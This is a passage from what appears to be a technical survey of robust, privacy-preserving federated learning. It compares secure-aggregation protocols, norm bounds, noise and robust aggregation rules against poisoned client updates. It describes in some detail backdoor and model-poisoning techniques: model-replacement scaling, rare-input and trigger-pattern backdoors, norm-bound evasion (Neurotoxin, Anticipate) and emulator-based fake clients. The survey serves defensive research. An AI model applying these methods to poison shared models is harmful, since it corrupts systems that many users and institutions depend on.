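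*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives the two servers unequal work. One receives the long vectors, encrypted with the same kind of encryption as in Armadillo, and the other receives only the short keys. In the basic version, the second server's work doesn't depend on the size of the model, so a laptop is enough. This could make it easier to find an independent organisation to run that server. A stronger version also identifies whichever party causes the protocol to stop.

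For vectors with 262,144 entries, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that TAPAS is 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as Elsa. One variant relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve, but its proofs may accept updates somewhat above the bound. The variant based on ordinary group arithmetic proves the exact bound.

| System | What it can check | What a malicious client can do to the round |
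|---|---|---|
| RoFL, ACORN-detect | Euclidean length, largest entry | Force a restart |
| ACORN-robust | Euclidean length, largest entry | Cause extra rounds of communication |
| Armadillo | Euclidean length, largest entry | Get itself removed |
| EIFFeL | Any condition on the update | Unclear from the conflicting accounts |
| NOMAI | General conditions, including norm bounds | Force an abort |
| TAPAS, stronger version | Euclidean length, largest entry | Force an abort, but not anonymously |

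### Backdoors under a norm bound

The designers of these systems disagree about how much protection a norm bound gives. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou write in TAPAS that earlier work considered norm checks sufficient against poisoning. Ma and colleagues call these bounds a first line of defence that more sophisticated attacks can evade, and Lycklama and colleagues also say they don't prevent every attack. Backdoor experiments support the more cautious view.

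The best-known backdoor attack does depend on long updates. In model replacement, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trains a model X that contains the backdoor, and sends n times the difference between X and the current model w. Near convergence the other updates nearly cancel out, so the server computes

w + (1/n) · n(X − w) = X

and adopts the attacker's model in a single round. If X − w has length 1 and there are 30 clients, the malicious update has length 30. A bound of 1 reduces its effect to a thirtieth of what the attacker intended.

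In 2019, Ziteng Sun and colleagues proposed defending against such attacks by clipping updates and adding a small amount of random noise, and reported that this stopped them without harming ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Hongyi Wang and colleagues responded with attacks that need no scaling. These plant backdoors on rare inputs, for example by making the model label photographs of aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks.

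Lycklama and colleagues compared common and rare targets to explain the conflicting results. The common targets were ordinary 7s, which the attacker wanted the model to read as 1s, and green cars, which the attacker wanted it to label as birds. The rare targets were 7s written in the European style and the Southwest planes. Each round included one malicious client, out of 30 clients in the digit task and 40 in the photo task. The table shows what happened to the backdoor when the bound was 1.5 times the median length.

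| Target | Attack in one round, no bound | Attack in one round, bound | Attack in every round, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | Works, but almost gone after a few rounds | Fails | Works less than 10% of the time |
| Rare inputs | Works and lasts longer, at least 200 rounds for digits | Fails | Works half the time after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 rounds (photos) |

Honest clients have many ordinary 7s, so their updates keep correcting the damage. Hardly any of them have European 7s, and none have the Southwest planes, so almost nothing counteracts the attacker's small changes and they accumulate. When the attacker used images of random noise, which resemble no honest client's data, the model memorised them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

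Attackers can make common inputs rare instead of finding naturally rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues added a fixed pattern of pixels to common images, which made those images unusual. The backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points for digits and more than 25 for photos. An attacker who can place a sticker on an object or choose an odd phrase can probably create a rare input in a similar way.

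A backdoor on common inputs can also succeed if enough clients are malicious. In the digit task, its success rate was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but exceeded 50% at 26.7%. In the photo task, the success rate exceeded 50% when half the clients were malicious.

The bound removes much of the advantage of sending an invented update. Without a bound, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 50 times as many clients for data poisoning as for direct manipulation. With the bound, clients that only changed the labels of their training data and then followed the protocol were usually at least half as successful as clients that could send anything. The clients that could send anything used three attacks designed to get around the bound, including Neurotoxin, which changes only weights that honest clients rarely update, and Anticipate, which simulates future rounds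 to find an update that will survive them.

Ma and colleagues cite a later study in which a bound at the 90th percentile of the lengths of honest updates almost stopped scaled-up backdoor attacks. This agrees with RoFL's results, since those attacks depend on length, and is consistent with the finding that rare-input attacks succeed without scaling. Lycklama and colleagues still consider the bound useful because an attacker among millions of phones will rarely be selected many times, though this reason doesn't apply to a small consortium.

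### Adding noise

Adding noise could limit the slow attacks that clipping allows, by drowning out small malicious contributions. The server can add the noise to the total, so this defence works with secure aggregation and needs no proof from the clients. The server can be trusted to do this because it is protecting its own model.

Differential privacy measures the effect. Suppose that, over the whole of training, replacing one client's data or updates can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Then f clients together can change it by at most a factor of

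e^(fε)

With ε = 0.1 and ten malicious clients, the factor is about 2.7, so a backdoor with a 1% chance of appearing without them would have at most a 2.7% chance with them. With 100 malicious clients, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless. An ε as small as 0.1 also requires a lot of noise unless the number of honest clients is very large.

Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against rare-input backdoors, but they did not test this. Noise would probably also make the model worse on honest clients' rare data, because the model learns both in much the same way, by memorising examples that few clients have. Enough noise to stop it learning one attacker's false label may also stop it learning a rare disease from one hospital's data.

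### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the hidden vector included in the sum satisfies a stated condition. The condition can refer to public values, so norm proofs are also useful for other aggregation rules. In centred clipping, the server knows the reference v, so it can turn a commitment to u into a commitment to u − v and require a proof that this difference is shorter than τ. For hidden sign votes, a proof that each entry lies between −1 and 1 would prevent a client from voting −59.

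A client can't prove on its own that its update is close to the median or to its nearest neighbours, because it doesn't know the other updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server proves that it has correctly excluded outliers, and the proof reveals no updates to outside auditors. But the server itself sees every update unencrypted. The design omits privacy from the server because handling it together with robustness and public proofs would have been too much for one paper.

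A norm proof also does not show that the update came from training. A client can send any vector of length B or less, including an honest update with its direction reversed. A stronger proof could show that the client ran the prescribed training program on data it had committed to, which would rule out invented updates, but it would not show that the data are accurate. A client that labels Southwest planes as trucks and then trains as instructed could provide a valid proof in every round.

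## How many malicious clients to expect, and what deployed systems do

Every defence described so far tolerates only a limited number of malicious clients. The medians need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean and Krum also need a value for f, the number of malicious clients to tolerate. But the server cannot count malicious clients, because a careful one looks like an honest client with unusual data. The operator has to guess f from how the system admits clients and what an attack would cost.

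*LiD-FL* relaxes the need for an honest majority. It trains a list of models and updates the list by a vote, so that with a fixed probability at least one model in the list is sound. It still needs a minimum share of honest clients, and the guarantee doesn't include a way to identify the sound model.

### One attacker, many clients

One person can control many of the accounts or devices that a server counts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes this as practical, since an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop with an Android emulator. One machine can run many emulators, and Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr point out in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) that this is much cheaper than breaking into real phones and evading their anti-malware software.

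The number of fake clients an attacker needs grows with the number of honest ones. To make up 10% of the clients, an attacker needs 1,000 fake phones if there are 9,000 honest users, and 100 million if there are 900 million.

Fake clients have no real data, but they can do damage without it. In the attack that *MPAF* (2022) introduced, the attacker picks a random, useless model θ′, and every fake client sends

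λ · (θ′ − θ)

where θ is the current model and λ is a large number. This pulls the model towards the useless one in every round. With 10% fake clients, the attack reduced accuracy by 32% on a shopping data set, even though the server used the trimmed mean.

Device attestation makes fake clients more expensive. The operating system or a service such as Android's SafetyNet certifies that a request comes from a genuine, unmodified device, and an emulator should fail this check. If the check works, the attacker needs a real phone for each extra client. Attestation doesn't verify the data on the phone, so an owner who deliberately types nonsense still passes.

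### A bad draw

Malicious clients can be a small minority of the population and still make up half of those the server selects in a round. Suppose 20% of a large population is malicious and the server selects ten clients at random. The chance that exactly k of them are malicious is

C(10, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. This gives 2.64% for five malicious clients, 0.55% for six, 0.08% for seven and less than 0.01% for more. The total is about 3.3%, so in a run of 500 rounds the attackers would hold at least half the places about 16 times. With 50 clients per round, the chance falls to about two in a million per round, or 0.1% over the whole run.

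Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general condition. Let the server select m clients in each of T rounds and use a rule that tolerates q malicious clients among them, where q/m lies between the malicious fraction δ and one half. With probability at least p, no round contains more than q malicious clients if

m ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(q/m, δ)

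D measures how far apart two fractions are:

D(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With 20% malicious clients, 500 rounds and p = 99%, sampling 53 clients is enough to keep the attackers below half. However, a rule that tolerates 26 malicious clients out of 53 has a robustness coefficient κ of at least 26, so its error can be very large. Sampling 225 clients keeps the malicious share to at most a third, for which the lower bound on κ is 1. Allouah and colleagues also show that larger samples keep reducing the error, but the gains become small beyond a certain size.

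The damage malicious clients can do in a bad round depends on the aggregation rule. If they are a majority, they can set the median to any value they like. If each update's norm is limited to B, they can't move the average further than B from zero, even if every client in the round is malicious.

### The argument for much smaller fractions

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most research assumes far more malicious clients than a real service would face. They found that papers on leading attacks assumed up to 25% of clients were malicious, and papers on defences up to 50%. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

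They classify attacks by whether the attacker controls the updates or only the data, whether it can see the current model, and whether it can adapt during training. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic:

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Training examples | The client's software and its update |
| Access to the current model | None | Whenever the server selects a compromised client |
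| Timing | Once, before training | Adapted in every round |
| Largest realistic share of clients | 0.1% | 0.01% |

In an app with a billion installations, these shares are a million phones and 100,000 phones.

The limits reflect the cost of an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so the phones for 0.01% of a billion installations would cost $2.5 million, and the phones for 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep its software compatible with an app that changes often. Someone who controlled that many people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

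Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, with three data sets: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). In their introduction, they report these results for the plain average:

| Data set | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
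| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did much better, losing less than one percentage point in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the strongest model poisoning attack had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and norm bounding lost less than five points. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a norm bound is enough for services with many phones. Norm bounding takes about as much computation as a plain average, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round with 5,000 clients.

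They also find that limiting how much data each client may contribute is an effective defence against data poisoning. A client then can't strengthen its update by training on thousands of mislabelled examples.

### Objections to the production-scale results

The result for the plain average depends on how the experiment measures accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. In the FEMNIST test, 0.01% of clients is about three. The server selects at least one of them in about 0.5% of rounds, so about 92% of 500-round runs select a malicious client at least once. The attackers multiply their update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, and Shejwalkar and colleagues say that one such update completely poisons the model and prevents further learning. The accuracy in the table can therefore come from a round before the attack destroyed the model.

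A server could limit this damage by testing the model after each round and restoring the previous version if accuracy collapses. This test would detect a factor of 10²⁰ even in a secure sum. An attacker who used a smaller factor would be harder to detect, and the service would lose a round of training each time it restored the previous version.

The figures are also inconsistent. The introduction reports that model poisoning on FEMNIST causes a loss of ten points and data poisoning a loss of two, while the results section gives about two and five, respectively. On the two smaller data sets, 0.01% of clients is half a client for Purchase and a tenth of one for CIFAR-10, so the experiment presumably simulated how often a malicious client would appear instead of fixing which clients were malicious.

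The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. They also depend on the size of the service. A hundred phones would cost $2,500 and make up 0.00001% of a billion clients, but 10% of a thousand. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with a few thousand clients as production use, and in a system that small, one malicious phone can make up more than 0.01% of clients.

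For consortia of institutions, they tested only data poisoning, which had no effect with 50 institutions, even when the server took a plain average of their updates. They dismiss model poisoning because institutions sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk prosecution. These are good reasons to expect few deliberate attacks, but such safeguards offer less protection against faults. A broken program at one hospital can send an update as damaging as an attacker's.

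The limits also assume that fake accounts are already under control. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company facing millions of them should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that attackers can't add fake clients to Gboard or Siri at scale, but think other systems are more exposed, such as apps built on third-party federated learning software, social networks with many fake accounts, and networks of cameras or routers that attackers can rent through botnets. They also propose a hybrid attack that removes the need to choose between a few compromised clients with real data and many fake clients without it. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data and uses it to supply many fake clients with realistic examples.

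### What later attack studies assume

Later studies have only partly adopted the smaller fractions. *BadSampler* (2024) aims for an attack that works within the production ranges from Shejwalkar and colleagues, and states that its experiments follow all of them. *XFED* (2026) adopts their client sampling but not their malicious fraction. In its test with many devices, the server selects 100 of 10,000 clients per round, and 20% of the clients are malicious.

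The attackers in *XFED* act without coordinating. Against one defence, their attack had up to 20 times the impact of three earlier attacks. The paper suggests that some results differ from its tests on institutions because a few rounds may contain few attackers or none. That explanation is unlikely, because a round has 20 attackers on average, about 95% of rounds have between 12 and 28, and the chance of a round with none is about one in five billion. The test shows what uncoordinated attackers can do when 20% of clients are malicious, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim about 0.01%.

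There is some theoretical support for using simpler rules against weaker attackers. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that if attackers can only change labels and clients' data differ enough, the plain average withstands the attack better than leading robust rules, and its error is optimal up to a constant factor. The result doesn't cover clients that can send any vector.

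### Guessing f wrongly

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum had an advantage in these tests because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues define them, both rules are given the actual number of malicious clients in each round. A real server has only an estimate of that number, written f̂.

If the estimate f̂ is too low, the error can be unlimited. In the earlier example, eight honest clients sent values near 1 and two malicious clients sent −29. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 returned 0.95. With f̂ = 1, it would drop one −29 and the highest value, 1.2, but keep the other −29 and return about −2.8. If the attackers had sent −29 million, it would return about −3.6 million.

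Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that an aggregation rule guaranteed to withstand f̂ malicious clients can fail if there is even one more, though some such rules tolerate more. The medians have no setting for f̂, so they can't fail because it was set too low while most clients are honest.

An estimate that is too high has a cost as well. If a rule can tolerate f̂ malicious clients but only f are present, Chen and colleagues prove that its robustness coefficient satisfies

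κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 100 clients, this gives the following lower bounds:

| Estimate f̂ | No malicious clients | Five malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.07 |

Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. The formula therefore reliably predicts how the error grows with f̂, but not how large the error is for a particular rule.

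Because the server samples clients, it has to overestimate how many are malicious in a typical round. If 5% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 100 clients per round, an average of five will be malicious. To be 99% sure of never underestimating that number in 500 rounds, the server has to set its estimate, f̂, to 16. In a typical round, the lower bound on κ is then more than three times what it would be with the correct value of f̂.

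### The cost when nobody attacks

If no clients are malicious, this becomes the no-attack bound given earlier, f̂/(n − f̂). Yang, Shi and Li (2025), who proved that bound, show in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the same conflict between robustness and accuracy carries over to training. They prove tight lower bounds on how fast gradient descent can converge with a robust rule when every client is honest, and their experiments agree with these bounds.

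The trimmed mean reaches the lower bound on the error exactly. With 100 honest clients and f̂ = 10, its coefficient is 0.11, compared with 0.96 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median. The medians don't need an estimate of f, but even when no clients are malicious, their coefficients are nearly as high as protection against 49 malicious clients would require.

Shejwalkar and colleagues give accuracies for CIFAR-10 that show how much this can matter. The data differed across 1,000 clients.

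| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average, norm bound, trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Ensemble of separately trained models | 74.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |
| Majority vote on signs | 35.1% |

The trimmed mean probably did so well because f̂ was set to 0, which makes it a plain average. A server that had to allow for attackers would lose some accuracy. The norm bound's result is more informative because it doesn't depend on f̂, although the method still requires a well-chosen limit. The medians lose about two points, and a large service that used one for protection would lose that accuracy even if no attack ever came.

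### What deployed systems run

Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that federated learning applications in practice aggregated updates only by plain averaging, and they gave efficiency as the reason. They cite documents about Google's Gboard, Apple's system, IBM's federated learning framework and WeBank, which uses federated learning to predict credit risk. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so its account of Gboard is close to first-hand, but its account of the other companies relies on what they had published. Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the statement in 2024, but this is not independent confirmation because Houmansadr is an author of both papers.

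If the statement was accurate, no deployed application used a median, a majority vote or bucketing at that time. The statement doesn't establish what Google or Apple ran in 2025 and 2026. It also covers only the aggregation rule, not whether a service adds noise for privacy, checks clients' inputs or processes updates in an enclave.

Secure aggregation is in practical use. Sedimo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that efficient protocols had made it possible to deploy it in large federated learning systems. They add that a single organisation typically collects the data in deployed applications, because it is hard to find a second that verifiably doesn't collude with the first. They are academic researchers describing these systems from outside, but their account suggests that designs with two independent servers face an organisational obstacle as well as a technical one. A plain average also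 fits these deployments well, since it needs only a sum.

Robust rules are available as research software. ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, includes both medians, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, centred clipping, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. It lets researchers set up clients, data and attacks in one configuration file and makes it easier to compare rules under the same conditions. Its existence is not evidence that any service uses these rules. Much of the evidence for combining robustness with secrecy also comes from prototypes and simulations, as with Giskard and Armadillo.
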